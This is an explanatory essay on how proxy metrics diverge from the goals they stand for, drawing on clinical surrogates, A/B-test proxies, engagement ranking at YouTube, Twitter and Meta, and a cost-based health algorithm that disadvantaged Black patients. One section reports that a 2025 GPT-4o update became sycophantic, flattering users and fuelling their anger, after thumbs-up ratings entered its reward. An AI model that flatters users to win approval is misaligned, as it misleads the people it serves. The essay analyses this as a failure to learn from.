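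Medical researchers have long had the same problem with surrogate endpoints, quick measurements that stand in for outcomes such as survival. In *Surrogate endpoints in clinical trials* (1989), the biostatistician Ross Prentice proposed the strict criterion that a test for whether the treatment affects the surrogate must also be a valid test for whether it affects the true outcome. This essentially requires the treatment's whole effect on the outcome to pass through the surrogate. If a drug also affects survival in some other way, the surrogate can fail to reflect that effect.

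The worst case is the surrogate paradox, in which a treatment improves a surrogate that is associated with a better outcome, but makes the outcome itself worse (*Incorporating Covariates into Measures of Surrogate Paradox Risk*). The best-known example is the Cardiac Arrhythmia Suppression Trial. The drugs encainide and flecainide suppressed irregular heartbeats, which were associated with cardiac deaths. But when researchers randomly gave heart-attack survivors either one of these drugs or a placebo, 63 of the 755 patients on the drugs (8.3%) died within an average of ten months, compared with 26 of the 743 on placebo (3.5%), according to Journal Watch.

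*Developing retinal biomarkers of neurological disease* lists three questions, proposed by the epidemiologist Tyler VanderWeele, for judging the risk of this paradox. They apply equally well to websites:

- Might the treatment harm the outcome without going through the surrogate? More notifications could bring people back this week while annoying them enough to leave later.
- Might something else explain why the surrogate and the outcome go together? Free time could explain why active users stay.
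- Might the treatment change the surrogate in different people from those for whom the surrogate matters? Suppose a change adds three clicks a week for half of users, whose clicks have no bearing on whether they stay, and removes one a week for the other half, who stay longer the more they click. Average clicks rise by one, and fewer people stay.

Prentice's criterion is too strict for most online experiments. A firm that launches a new ranking model, for example, keeps using it, so the model still affects users long after the firm measures the proxy. Meeting the criterion statistically also doesn't prove that the proxy causes the outcome, because the two may have common causes.

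Firms with many past experiments can instead check whether effects on the proxy have predicted effects on the goal, which medical researchers call trial-level surrogacy. *Surrogacy Beyond Prognosis* explains that a proxy can still predict survival when a drug has toxic side effects, as long as the toxicity is unrelated to the drug's effect on the proxy. But if the drugs that improve the proxy most are also the most toxic, improving it may bring no benefit.

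### Noise that looks like agreement

A firm sees only noisy estimates of the true treatment effects, and the noise can make a proxy look much better than it is. Suppose the group with the new version gets, by chance, a slightly larger share of keen users. That group will watch more in the first two weeks and stay longer, even if the new version has no effect. Across many experiments, these chance differences produce a correlation between the estimated effects on early viewing and retention that the product changes didn't cause.

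A firm can see the problem by randomly relabelling which users were in which group. This removes any real effects, but Sigerson and colleagues point out that the estimated effects on the proxy and the goal will still correlate strongly across experiments if the two metrics correlate across users.

Larger experiments reduce the bias in the estimated relationship between short-term and long-term effects, but running more experiments of the same size doesn't, because each one adds the same kind of noise. Bibaut and colleagues, who work at Netflix, plotted estimated effects on a short-term and a long-term metric for 96 comparisons. The slope of the fitted line was about 50% larger with a million users per experiment than with 15 million. They propose a correction that estimates how the two metrics vary together across users, then subtracts the noise that this shared variation would produce. It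 reduced the typical bias in the estimated covariance by about 63%.

### Building a proxy from past experiments

*Choosing a Proxy Metric from Past Experiments* (Tripuraneni, Richardson and colleagues, 2023) uses this kind of correction to build a proxy for the next experiment, and applies the method to 307 A/B tests from a large recommendation system.

They begin by estimating how the true effects vary. They assume that the true effects on the proxies and the long-term metric in each experiment are random draws from one distribution, whose covariance matrix is Λ. Each experiment then adds noise with its own covariance matrix, Ξ, which they can estimate from the variation among that experiment's users. The estimated effects therefore have covariance

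$$\Lambda + \Xi$$

Since they know Ξ fairly well, they can find the Λ that best explains the results of all the experiments together.

A made-up example from Tripuraneni and colleagues shows how much noise can inflate the correlation between a proxy and a long-term metric. The true effects on the two metrics each have a variance of 0.01, and their correlation is 0.2. The noise in each metric has a variance of 0.02, and the correlation between the two noise terms is 0.7. The estimated effects then have a variance of 0.03 and a covariance of 0.002 + 0.014 = 0.016, which gives a correlation of 0.53. A designer who didn't correct for the noise would overestimate the correlation by a factor of more than two. The example is deliberately extreme, but the noise in many of their real proxies had a correlation of about 0.6 with the noise in the long-term metric.

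The next step is to judge each proxy by what the designer will actually see, which is an estimate of the proxy effect. They define proxy quality as the correlation between this estimate and the true long-term effect:

$$\text{quality} = \frac{\rho}{\sqrt{1 + \dfrac{\text{noise variance}}{\text{variance of true proxy effects}}}}$$

Here ρ is the correlation between the true effects. The noise variance is inversely proportional to the number of users, so a proxy's quality depends on the size of the experiment as well as on ρ.

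Finally, they combine several proxies into a composite, a weighted average whose weights maximise this quality. The mathematics is the same as for choosing investments with the best ratio of return to risk. A proxy gets more weight if the true effects on it correlate with those on the goal, and less if it is noisy or largely repeats another proxy.

In the hypothetical example below, a firm can use the number of days people visit (ρ = 0.9) or their clicks (ρ = 0.5) as a proxy. With a million users, the noise variance for days visited is eight times the true effects' variance, while for clicks it is half. The true effects on the two proxies have equal variances and a correlation of 0.5, and their noise is independent.

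| Users in the experiment | Quality of days visited | Quality of clicks | Best weights (days / clicks) | Quality of composite |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 million | 0.30 | 0.41 | 21% / 79% | 0.48 |
| 10 million | 0.67 | 0.49 | 61% / 39% | 0.72 |
| 100 million | 0.87 | 0.50 | 88% / 12% | 0.87 |

With fewer than about 2.8 million users, the firm would do better with clicks, even though days visited is by far the more closely correlated proxy. The usual advice to choose the more closely correlated proxy fails here even without gaming or unusual behaviour. The composite beats both proxies in the smaller experiments, but has almost no advantage over days visited in the largest one.

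Tripuraneni and colleagues tested their composite on experiments they hadn't used to fit it. They compared its sensitivity and proxy score with those of three individual metrics and an older kind of composite that uses the same weights in every experiment. Sensitivity is the share of experiments in which a metric changes significantly. The proxy score counts how often the proxy and the long-term metric change significantly in the same direction, subtracts how often they change in opposite directions, and rescales the result.

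| Metric | Sensitivity | Proxy score | Proxy quality |
|---|---|---|---|
| New composite | 0.181 | 0.666 | 0.302 |
| Older composite | 0.182 | 0.611 | 0.279 |
| Metric 1 | 0.062 | 0.611 | 0.174 |
| Metric 2 | 0.368 | 0.222 | 0.258 |
| Metric 3 | 0.166 | 0.104 | 0.030 |

The new composite did best on both proxy score and quality, but a quality of 0.302 is still low. If the effects are normally distributed around zero, the composite's estimate has the same sign as the true long-term effect in about 60% of experiments, compared with 59% for the older composite. But firms don't act on every result, and a statistically significant change in the proxy is a better guide to the long-term effect than a typical change.

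The method also assumes that the next experiment comes from the same distribution as the past ones. Tripuraneni and colleagues found no strong evidence against this in their data, but they acknowledge that the assumption is strong and won't suit every application.

### Trading agreement for sensitivity

Zito, Greaves and colleagues (2023) show in *Pareto Optimal Proxy Metrics* that this trade-off is common. They compared 70 metrics over more than 300 experiments on a large recommendation system. More sensitive metrics tended to have a lower correlation with the long-term result. The short-term version of the long-term metric had the highest correlation and the lowest sensitivity.

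They look for every weighted average of metrics that is Pareto optimal, meaning that no other weighted average has both higher sensitivity and higher correlation. This way, they don't have to decide in advance how much each property matters. They divide sensitivity into narrow bands and find the weights with the highest correlation in each band. Someone still has to choose one proxy from the resulting list. Proxies with high correlation put most of their weight on the short-term version of the goal, while those with high sensitivity give more weight to narrower, more responsive metrics.

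Zito and colleagues' long-term metric was the number of people using the service each day, averaged over the last week of a 30-day experiment. They chose a proxy and checked it on more than 500 experiments from the following six months. The proxy was 8.5 times as sensitive as the short-term version of that metric. When the long-term metric changed significantly, the proxy did too in 72% of cases, compared with about 40% for the short-term version. The proxy never changed significantly in the opposite direction, although they have seen that happen in under 1% of experiments in other analyses.

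This is a very good result, but it mostly concerns experiments with a clear long-term effect. The reported figures imply that the long-term metric did not change significantly in at least about four-fifths of the experiments where the proxy did. In these unclear cases, the long-term metric still moved in the same direction as the proxy on average, so the proxy was probably informative, but any single launch based on it could still have been useless.

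Zito and colleagues also chose the proxy using correlations that they hadn't corrected for shared noise, which they acknowledge is hard to distinguish from real agreement. Shared noise probably inflates the correlation most for the short-term version of the goal, because it is the same metric measured on the same users a few weeks earlier.

They recommend trying to improve the experiment before building a proxy. A firm can sometimes measure the goal directly by running the test for longer, including more users, or counting only the users whom the change affected.

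### Netflix's test on 200 experiments

A surrogate index is a prediction of the long-term result from one or more short-term measurements. The firm fits a model that predicts each user's long-term result, then runs an A/B test and compares the average predictions for the two groups.

In *Evaluating the Surrogate Index as a Decision-Making Tool Using 200 A/B Tests* (Zhang, Zhao and colleagues, 2023), Netflix researchers tested a simple form of the surrogate index on past experiments with its personalisation algorithms. The index used a metric's daily values over the first 14 days to predict its average over 63 days. For 1,098 new versions, the researchers compared the conclusions from the index with those from the full 63 days.

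The index and the 63-day results agreed on whether an effect was positive, negative or not significant about 95% of the time. But about 79% of the 63-day results weren't significant, so a rule that always reported no significant effect would have agreed about 79% of the time. The figures for launches are more informative. Of the versions that would have been launched based on the index, 79% had a significant positive effect over 63 days. Those launches would have included 65% of all versions with a significant positive effect over 63 days, and none with a significant negative effect.

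Missing a third of the successes may be acceptable if shorter tests let a company run many more of them. Zhang and colleagues estimate that Netflix would need about 53% more two-week tests to get the same total gain, while shortening tests from two months to two weeks could allow up to 300% more. This assumes that the extra tests require few resources, that the new ideas are as good as the old ones, and that the gains from different launches add up.

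The test probably overstates how well the index tracks the true effects. The first 14 days make up 22% of the 63-day average, and both measurements come from the same users, so they share some noise. The gaps between the index and the 63-day result were heavy-tailed, though this matters little when a firm launches every version that passes a modest threshold.

Netflix has since moved towards composite proxies. *Evaluating Decision Rules Across Many Weak Experiments* (2025) compares a new composite with the company's previous proxy. For each, it estimates how much the long-term metric would have gained in total if Netflix had used that proxy to decide launches in 123 past tests. The new composite did better, and Netflix had computed it for 257 tests by the time the paper came out.

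### Using the proxy and the goal together

A firm often has some data on the goal by the end of an experiment, even if they are noisy. Chou (2026), in *Blending Proxy Metrics with a North Star*, proposes using a weighted average of the proxy and the goal, with more weight on the goal in larger experiments. (A north star is the metric that a firm most wants to improve.)

He applied this to 15 tests at Netflix with 50 new versions, using the number of clicks as a proxy for the number of plays. About 60% of the versions had a significant effect on clicks and 25% on plays. With fewer than about 2 million users per group, the best rule put all its weight on clicks. At 5 million, the typical size, it gave clicks 52% and plays 48%, and at 25 million it gave plays about 90%. Chou estimated that the blend was better than either metric alone throughout this range. Using only clicks was better than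 using only plays, even though plays were the goal.

Relying only on a proxy becomes riskier in one respect as experiments grow, because a change with no effect on the goal can still have a real effect on the proxy, and a larger experiment is more likely to detect it. Under the settings of Chou's simulation, with a correlation of 0.8 between the true effects, launching based on the proxy alone would let through about 28% of changes that do nothing for the goal when each group has 1,000 users, and about 45% when each has 20,000. Testing the goal directly would let through 5% in both cases.

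Chou shows that a firm with an excellent proxy should divide its users among more and smaller experiments than a firm with a poor one.

### What platforms have learned

The experts Sigerson and colleagues consulted mostly prefer simple proxies. They find it hard to improve on the short-term version of the goal, at least for deciding what to launch. People can also lose trust in complicated indices, because nobody can explain why the indices moved. The simple approach works less well for radical changes to a product and for rare events such as travel bookings, where most users do nothing measurable during a short test.

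They also agreed that short-term and long-term effects rarely have opposite signs. The exceptions tend to involve content quality, aggressive attempts to make money from players of online games, and some pricing experiments. For example, when Facebook began sending some users only the more relevant notifications, they spent less time on the site at first, but after a year they spent more than the users who still got every notification.

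The evidence that reversals are rare is weaker than the consensus suggests. Firms usually stop a test early if the results look terrible, and they save long tests for their most important changes, so the tests with long-term results aren't a representative sample. Sigerson and colleagues themselves say that systematic public evidence is scarce.

To estimate the weights in a composite metric from experiments alone, a firm needs at least as many long-term experiments as the composite has metrics, and many firms don't have enough relevant ones. They can use ordinary user data instead, but correlations across users can be misleading. In a 21-month experiment on advertising at the music service Pandora, methods based on ordinary user data often gave biased estimates of the long-term effects, sometimes with the wrong sign. The experts therefore recommend running at least a few long experiments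 to check the proxy, even if there are too few to build it from.

### When teams start aiming at the proxy

A proxy that worked on past launches can stop working once teams design changes to raise it, which is the causal failure described earlier. One of the experts gave the example of a firm that finds that engagement after seven days is a good predictor of engagement after 60. If the firm then sends everyone a notification every seven days, it will raise the proxy in a way that few past experiments did, so the old correlation is little use for predicting engagement after 60 days.

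In *When Proxy Metrics Break*, Mårten Schultzberg, a data scientist at Spotify, describes teams that raised a proxy by 20% and later found that the long-term metric had barely moved. He uses likes to explain how this can happen. People who like a song probably intend to hear it again, so likes are a plausible proxy for staying with the service, and better recommendations should raise both. But a team can also raise likes by making the button bigger or adding an animation. This is an anecdote from a company blog, without data, but the mechanism is simple and the effect could be large.

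Suppose that for ordinary changes, the effects on likes and on the goal have a correlation of 0.8. Changes aimed at the like button have no effect on the goal, and their effects on likes have twice the standard deviation of those of ordinary changes. If 5% of experiments target the button, the overall correlation is still 0.73, but those experiments produce 27% of the largest gains in likes (gains above two standard deviations of the ordinary effects). If teams notice what gets rewarded and half of experiments target the button, the correlation falls to 0.36 and the share rises to 87%. The firm could not have seen this problem in its historical data, because likes were closely correlated with the goal when it chose them as a proxy.

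Correcting for noise doesn't solve this problem, since the effects on likes are real. A bigger like button, for instance, might raise likes without making people listen for longer. Schultzberg suggests asking before each change whether it should improve the long-term result or only the proxy, and using several proxies that are hard to raise by the same means.

Firms can also keep checking the proxy against the goal. After a successful test, Spotify often leaves 10% of users on the old version for several weeks to compare how many in each group are still using the service. Zito and colleagues refit their proxy every five or six months, and recommend withholding all launches based on it from one group of users for a long time. If everyone else does no better than this group on the long-term metric, the proxy has probably stopped working, although the comparison won't show which launches were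 useless.

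## Clicks, watch time and thumbs-up as measures of what users value

A platform's logs never record what people value on reflection. A streaming service can eventually count how many members stayed, for example, but not how many were glad they did. The only way to check how closely a proxy tracks what people value is therefore to ask them, and their answers are imperfect too.

The usual proxy is engagement, meaning anything a user does with an item, such as clicking, watching, liking or commenting. Most large platforms rank their feeds mainly by predicted engagement because they have so much data on what users do.

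### YouTube's moves from clicks to watch time to surveys

In 2011, YouTube's recommendations relied heavily on clicks. In YouTube's 2021 account of its recommendation system, Cristos Goodrow, a vice-president of engineering, gives an example of how this went wrong. A tennis fan looking for Wimbledon highlights clicks on a video whose title and thumbnail suggest it shows them, but finds someone in a bedroom talking about the match. If the fan opens three such videos before finding real highlights, the misleading videos get three clicks and the highlights get one.

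YouTube began using watch time to rank videos in 2012. Watch time is probably a closer proxy than clicks for what users value, because people tend to abandon a video that isn't what they wanted, and it is easy to record for every view. The number of views immediately fell by 20%. In its announcement, *YouTube Now: Why We Focus on Watch Time*, YouTube reported that total viewing time had gone up, and took longer viewing as a sign that people were happier. This is weak evidence, because ranking videos by watch time should raise watch time whether or not anyone is happier. More viewing also brought in more revenue, which gave YouTube another reason to favor the metric.

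Creators were already trying to game the system by making videos shorter, so that viewers would finish a larger share of them, or longer, to collect more minutes. YouTube warned that neither trick would reliably work, because it credited a video for its contribution to the whole viewing session. But this rule still rewards anything that keeps people watching.

People sometimes keep watching things they don't value. Goodrow admits to staying up late watching random videos when he could have been learning a language. In research by Mozilla, the non-profit behind the Firefox browser, participants described "guilty pleasures" that they watched but didn't want YouTube to recommend again.

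Arab News reported in November 2017 that YouTube had begun using a satisfaction measure from a large, continuing survey that January. Jim McFadden, a YouTube engineer, had been moved by a recorded speech and realised that "there's nothing really in our data about how much I like this." One version of the survey asked people to rate a video they had watched in the past week on a scale from "one of the best" to "one of the worst". YouTube also gave less weight to thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, which people use for different reasons.

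By 2021, YouTube had a measure called valued watchtime, which counts only the time people spend on videos they rate four or five stars. An hour spent watching a video rated three stars adds nothing to the total.

Survey ratings should be closer to what people value, but they cover only a small share of viewing. In 2017 YouTube was surveying nearly 10% of its 1.5 billion users, and each of them could rate only a few of the videos they watched. YouTube trained a model to predict the ratings viewers would have given the rest, and holds some survey answers back from training to check the predictions. Goodrow's account doesn't give the results of that check, so outsiders can't tell how much more closely the new proxy tracks what viewers value.

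They also cannot tell how much it affects the rankings. According to Arab News, YouTube's chief goal in 2017 was still to maximise viewing time, and Mozilla later argued that the company continued to put engagement first. In September 2026 Todd Beaupré, a senior director at YouTube, said that "no metric on its own is a good indicator of value" and that the weights vary between people and over time for the same person. PPC Land's *Subscribers skip 90% of uploads in their feed, YouTube director says*, which reported the interview, noted that he gave no supporting data.

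### The Twitter audit

Researchers outside Twitter (now X) compared its engagement ranking with what users said they wanted. For *Engagement, user satisfaction, and the amplification of divisive content on social media*, Milli, Carroll and colleagues (2025) recruited 806 American users in February 2023. Each installed a browser extension that collected the first ten tweets Twitter's ranking would have shown them, while covering the page so they couldn't read the tweets yet. The researchers also collected the ten newest tweets from the accounts each person followed.

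Participants then answered questions about each of these tweets in random order, including whether they wanted to be shown tweets like it (yes, indifferent or no). People could take part up to four times, which produced 1,730 sets of answers.

The table shows how the engagement ranking differed from the chronological one. The unit is the standard deviation of participants' average answers about the chronological tweets.

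| Outcome | All tweets | Political tweets only |
|---|---|---|
| Reader wants to see tweets like this | +0.06 | −0.18 |
| Anger the author expressed | +0.47 | +0.75 |
| Anger the reader felt | +0.27 | +0.37 |

Overall, people liked the tweets selected by engagement ranking very slightly better than those they would have seen in chronological order, so engagement is of some use as a proxy. But they liked the political tweets it selected less than the political tweets they would have seen in chronological order. A designer would have missed this by checking the proxy only on all tweets together, or by checking it against time spent, because Twitter's own experiments had found that engagement ranking kept people on the site longer.

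The engagement ranking also selected tweets that were more partisan and more hostile to the reader's political opponents (both +0.24). After reading them, people felt worse about the other side (−0.17) and slightly better about their own (+0.08). The chronological tweets came from accounts that participants followed, so their choices of whom to follow can't easily explain these differences. But the ranking may have influenced those choices over several years.

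Milli and colleagues then built a third feed from the same tweets by taking the ten that each person most wanted to see. It was less angry and less partisan than the engagement feed, and it made readers happier. However, almost all of the drop in partisanship came from showing fewer tweets from the other side. Readers also saw less hostility towards their own side, but about as much as before towards their opponents. When the researchers broke ties in favour of tweets without such hostility, the feed became much less hostile and no longer showed people more of their own side.

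This third feed is a limited test. It scores best on stated preference by construction, so it can show how the content would differ but not whether people would be more satisfied after a month of using it. It also involved very little optimisation pressure. The two original feeds shared 2.35 tweets on average, according to the 2023 preprint by Milli and colleagues, so the third feed selected ten tweets from about 18, whereas a platform would select from thousands. The participants weren't typical users either. They came from a paid survey site, had agreed to install an extension, and were younger and more Democratic than Twitter users in a national survey.

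The audit does avoid a problem platforms face when they study their own logs. *What We Know About Using Non-Engagement Signals in Content Ranking* (Cunningham, Pandey and colleagues, 2024) draws on a workshop that included people from seven platforms. Many participants had found that engaging posts tended to be lower quality, but they warned that this relationship is hard to measure on the posts people see. Suppose a post gets into the feed only if it is very engaging or very good. Any dull post in the feed must then be good, so engagement and quality will look negatively related there, even if they are unrelated among all posts. Half of the tweets in the audit came from a feed that didn't select for either.

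### ChatGPT's thumbs-up buttons

Chatbots have this problem too. In April 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, the model behind ChatGPT, and withdrew it days later because it was sycophantic. The updated model flattered people, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and encouraged impulsive actions. About 500 million people used ChatGPT each week at the time.

OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) explains that the company trains its models by reinforcement learning on a weighted mix of reward signals, which cover things like whether an answer is correct, helpful and safe. The update added a signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. OpenAI says this signal is often useful, since a thumbs-down usually means something went wrong. But users sometimes prefer a reply that agrees with them, and OpenAI believes that the changes in the update together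 weakened the main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy.

Each change had looked beneficial when OpenAI tested it separately. A made-up example shows how separate tests can miss a problem that changes cause together. Suppose the main signal scores an honest reply 0.3 points higher than a flattering one, and three new signals each score the flattering one 0.4 points higher. If a designer gives one new signal 15% of the weight and the main signal the rest, the honest reply still wins by about 0.2. If all three new signals get 15% each, the flattering reply wins by 0.015.

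OpenAI's account is an early assessment and doesn't isolate the effect of the thumbs data. For example, the update also changed how the model used its memory of past conversations, and OpenAI had seen memory make sycophancy worse in some cases. In its first statement, which *Sycophancy in GPT-4o* (2025) quotes on OpenAI's community forum, the company blamed short-term feedback more generally. Ryan Lowe, a former OpenAI researcher, went further in a comment that *GPT-4o Sycophancy Post Mortem* reproduces. He called any use of thumbs-up data risky because people don't understand all the ways it can go wrong.

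The update passed most of its checks before launch. OpenAI's automated tests generally looked good, but none of those it used for launch decisions measured sycophancy. A small A/B test suggested that users liked the new model, but it relied on thumbs ratings, side-by-side preferences and usage patterns. OpenAI had just added thumbs ratings to training, and the other two signals could easily reward agreeable replies too. The A/B test was therefore not independent of training, and a more flattering model would probably do well on it.

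The only warning came from some of OpenAI's expert testers, who talk to each new model and said this one's behaviour felt slightly off. Their impression was vague and the numbers looked good, and OpenAI decided not to delay the launch. It finished the rollout on Friday 25 April, and by Sunday it could see that something was wrong. That night it changed the model's standing instructions to limit the damage, and on Monday it began restoring the previous version, which took about a day.

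Afterwards, OpenAI said it would add tests for sycophancy to its launch process and treat problems with a model's behaviour or personality as reasons to block a launch, even if the problems are hard to quantify and the A/B results look good. It also planned to give more weight to hands-on testing and to let some users volunteer to try certain models early.

These changes seem sensible, but testers will sometimes feel that a harmless update is slightly off, and a company that always listens to them will delay good updates. OpenAI doesn't say how often its testers had raised similar concerns about updates that turned out fine, so it is hard to know how much weight their impressions deserve. Still, a reversible delay of a week or two would have done little harm here.

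### What survey answers leave out

If thumbs and clicks are unreliable, survey answers are one alternative. *Towards End-to-End Alignment of User Satisfaction via Questionnaire in Video Recommendation* (2026) describes questionnaire data as sparse but directly reflecting a user's true satisfaction, which comes close to treating survey answers as the goal itself. Economists have traditionally been more sceptical of surveys and tend to trust what people do over what they say, partly because people may give the answer they think the questioner wants.

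Users' answers depend heavily on how a survey question is worded. Participants in Cunningham and colleagues' workshop had often seen different answers to "Do you like this post?" and "Is this post good for the world?" They also found it hard to get ratings below four on a five-point scale. Almost any tolerable video is worth someone's time, so asking whether a video was worth their time won't separate good videos from excellent ones. In 2018 YouTube tried a scale that ran from "not good" to "absolutely outstanding", with three grades of good in between.

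A platform can also choose a survey question that suits its own purposes. *Retentive Relevance* (Bakhshi, Nguyen and colleagues) describes a survey at Meta that measures whether people intend to come back. The answers may predict retention better than clicks do, but people can intend to return to something they wish they used less.

Surveys can also mislead because some people don't answer them. If 60% of viewers are satisfied with a video, and satisfied viewers are twice as likely to fill in the survey, 75% of responses will come from satisfied viewers. Platforms can give more weight to responses from groups that rarely answer, but this only works if the few who do answer resemble the rest of their group. Surveys still have an advantage over likes and thumbs, because the platform chooses at random whom to ask. A small group of very active users can supply most of the likes and thumbs, and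 some of them may be trying to promote or bury a post.

Even honest, representative survey answers may not measure everything the platform wants. Goodrow points out that someone may be very satisfied with a video claiming that the Earth is flat. YouTube therefore has human evaluators judge the quality of information and trains a separate model on their decisions. That model's output can overrule the satisfaction scores. A better survey wouldn't remove the need for this, because viewer satisfaction is only part of YouTube's goal.

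Surveys can ask about more than individual posts, such as how satisfied people are with the whole platform, but the answers barely change when the ranking changes. An internal Facebook document called such measures "often too noisy to give guidance in everyday product decisions."

### Predicting survey answers from behaviour

Five of the seven platforms at the workshop already used surveys about individual items, and several platforms had built models to predict the answers. This approach is attractive because a platform can use a few thousand answers to learn what to look for in the behaviour it records for everyone. A long watch might be a good sign for a lecture and a poor one for a video that keeps delaying its ending, and a model can learn the difference from the answers.

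Meta's *Adapting the Facebook Reels RecSys AI Model Based on User Feedback* (2026) reports how much surveying viewers helped on Facebook's short videos. Every day, Meta asks a random sample of viewers to rate from 1 to 5 how well the video they just saw matches their interests. It converts each rating to a yes or no, and trains a small model to predict that answer from the main ranking system's existing predictions and some additional features.

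| Measure | Older rules | Survey model |
|---|---|---|
| Share of all videos classified correctly | 59.5% | 71.5% |
| Share of predicted matches that were real | 48.3% | 63.2% |
| Share of real matches that it found | 45.4% | 66.1% |

These figures imply that about 39% of the videos were real matches. A rule that always predicted "no match" would have been right 61% of the time, slightly more often than Meta's older rules. The figures also imply that the correlation between predictions and people's answers rose from about 0.14, which is very weak, to 0.41, which is moderate.

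In an A/B test with more than 10 million users, the new model increased high survey ratings by 5.4% and reduced low ones by 6.8%. Some improvement is unsurprising because Meta trained the model on the same question, but total engagement also rose by 5.2% and, according to Meta, retention improved. At least in this case, the platform didn't have to give up engagement to show people what they said they wanted. However, Meta is reporting on its own product and gives no margins of error.

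Most such models seem to be weaker. One platform at the workshop reported a typical correlation of about 0.2 with real answers. By the formula for choosing the best of many candidates, using this proxy to select one video from 100 would improve the expected answer by about 0.5 standard deviations, slightly less than a viewer with perfect judgment would gain by picking the better of two.

That comparison may understate the model's accuracy, because some of the disagreement comes from noise in the answers. If an answer has a correlation of 0.7 with the person's considered opinion and the rest is random, a measured correlation of 0.2 implies a correlation of about 0.29 between the model and that opinion. Systematic errors are more serious. If people rate documentaries highly because they like to think of themselves as documentary viewers, the model will learn to recommend documentaries they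 don't enjoy. Testing the model on held-back answers won't reveal this, since those answers have the same bias.

The link between behaviour and answers can also change once the platform starts using it. Finishing a video might predict a high rating today. If the platform then promotes videos that people finish, creators have a reason to save the payoff for the last few seconds, and more people will finish videos that annoy them. Meta's daily surveys should pick this up, because they cover the videos that the current system recommends. To catch the documentary problem, the platform would need to ask a random sample of users a different question, such as whether they regret the time they spent yesterday, and never train on the answers.

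## Health-care cost as a measure of health need

A proxy can track the goal closely across a population and still be systematically wrong for one group. A widely studied example is a commercial score that American health systems used to decide which patients should get extra care. The score predicted how much each patient would cost, and its users treated that prediction as a measure of how much care the patient needed.

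Obermeyer, Powers and colleagues (2019), in *Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm*, obtained the score's inputs and predictions, along with patients' medical records, from a large academic hospital. Outside researchers rarely get this much access to a commercial algorithm. Their main sample covered 6,079 Black patients and 43,539 White patients from 2013 to 2015. They don't name the product, but Becker's Hospital Review, citing The Wall Street Journal, identified the seller as Optum, part of UnitedHealth Group.

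### Why the developers predicted cost

Care-management programmes give patients with complex health problems dedicated nurses, extra appointments and help coordinating their treatment. The programmes are expensive, so health systems want to enrol the patients who would benefit most. That benefit is hard to predict, so they assume the patients with the greatest needs will benefit most, and use an algorithm to find them. By industry estimates from the time, such tools scored about 200 million people in the United States each year.

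The algorithm used a year of a patient's insurance claims, including diagnoses, medications and costs but not race, to predict the patient's total medical spending in the following year. That spending was the algorithm's label, the machine-learning term for the quantity a model learns to predict. At this hospital, patients above the 97th percentile of the score automatically qualified for the programme, and doctors considered whether to enrol those between the 55th and 97th.

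Cost was a reasonable choice of label. Sicker patients need and receive more care on average, so cost and need are highly correlated. Cost is easier to measure than health, because insurance claims record it in detail and no single number describes a person's health. The programmes also aim partly to save money. Cost was the industry norm as well, and when the Society of Actuaries compared ten widely used algorithms, it judged them by how well they predicted cost.

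Black and White patients with similar scores had similar costs the following year, so a designer who checked for racial bias using only costs would have found little wrong. At the median score, costs averaged $5,147 for Black patients and $4,995 for White patients. In the top 5% of scores, they averaged $35,541 for Black patients and $34,059 for White patients.

### Sicker patients with the same score

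When Obermeyer and colleagues compared patients' health instead, they found that Black patients at the 97th percentile of the score had an average of 4.8 active chronic conditions, while White patients had 3.8. These counts may miss undiagnosed illnesses in people who see doctors less often. But laboratory tests and vital signs also showed that, at the same score, Black patients had higher blood pressure and cholesterol, more severe diabetes and anaemia, and worse kidney function.

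The gap arises because the health system spends less on Black patients than on equally ill White patients. Black patients cost an average of $1,801 less per year than White patients with the same number of chronic conditions. Their costs were lower for inpatient surgery and specialists but higher for emergency visits and dialysis. Everyone in the sample had insurance, so a lack of coverage can't explain the difference. Transport, work, childcare, distrust of doctors and the way doctors treat Black patients may all contribute, but the study can't separate their effects. Whatever the causes, a model that predicts costs accurately will predict lower costs for Black patients than for equally sick White patients.

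Comparing average costs alone would not have revealed this problem, because they were higher for Black patients in the sample ($8,442) than for White patients ($7,540). Black patients had 58% more chronic conditions but only 12% higher costs.

To estimate the effect on enrolment, Obermeyer and colleagues simulated a score without the gap. They replaced White patients just above the 97th-percentile cutoff with sicker Black patients just below it, until the patients at the margin were equally healthy. The share of Black patients above the cutoff rose from 17.7% to 46.5%.

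This simulation measures the disparity better than it forecasts what a new algorithm would do, because it used the conditions patients turned out to have, which an algorithm would need to predict. It also moved only Black patients above the cutoff, although some White patients below the cutoff were probably sicker than some White patients above it.

Doctors' judgement corrected only a little of the bias. About 19.2% of the patients who actually enrolled were Black, compared with 18.3% if the hospital had chosen at random among patients with similar scores. Enrolling the same number of patients by their predicted number of chronic conditions would have raised the share to 29.2%. Those patients would also have accounted for 7.6% of all active chronic conditions, instead of 3.3%. Doctors may have had good reasons for their choices that the data don't show, such as a patient's willingness to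 take part, but their judgement was not an effective safeguard against a biased score.

### Three labels compared

Obermeyer and colleagues then trained three new models on the hospital's data, changing only the label. One predicted total cost, another predicted avoidable cost (from emergency visits and hospital stays), and the third predicted the number of active chronic conditions. The table describes the patients each model placed in the top 3%.

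| Label | Share of all costs | Share of avoidable costs | Share of all chronic conditions | Black patients in this group |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Total cost | 16.5% | 18.7% | 10.5% | 14.1% |
| Avoidable cost | 14.2% | 21.5% | 13.0% | 21.0% |
| Active chronic conditions | 12.1% | 18.2% | 14.8% | 26.7% |

The models differ by at most 4.4 percentage points on the accuracy measures. The total-cost and chronic-condition models perform almost equally well on avoidable costs, but the share of Black patients is nearly twice as high under the chronic-condition model.

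The accuracy differences matter more than they seem to. The patients chosen by the chronic-condition model had 41% more chronic conditions than those chosen by the total-cost model. Testing all three models against chronic conditions would have given a designer a reason to reject total cost, whereas following the industry's practice of testing them against costs would have led the designer to choose it.

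A label isn't better just because a higher share of the patients it selects are Black. In *Racial Bias in Clinical and Population Health Algorithms*, Coots, Linn and colleagues (2024) reviewed seven disputed algorithms and argue that forcing equal selection rates can harm patients of every race, because groups can differ in real risk. They still agree that cost is a poor proxy for need, because the cost-based score selected healthier White patients over sicker Black ones.

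The number of chronic conditions is also a proxy, because the programme is meant to help patients and some sick patients may gain little from it. Avoidable cost might be closer to that aim. According to Obermeyer and colleagues, these programmes work mainly by preventing health crises, and they increase spending on primary care. The study doesn't measure who benefited, so it doesn't show which of the two labels is better.

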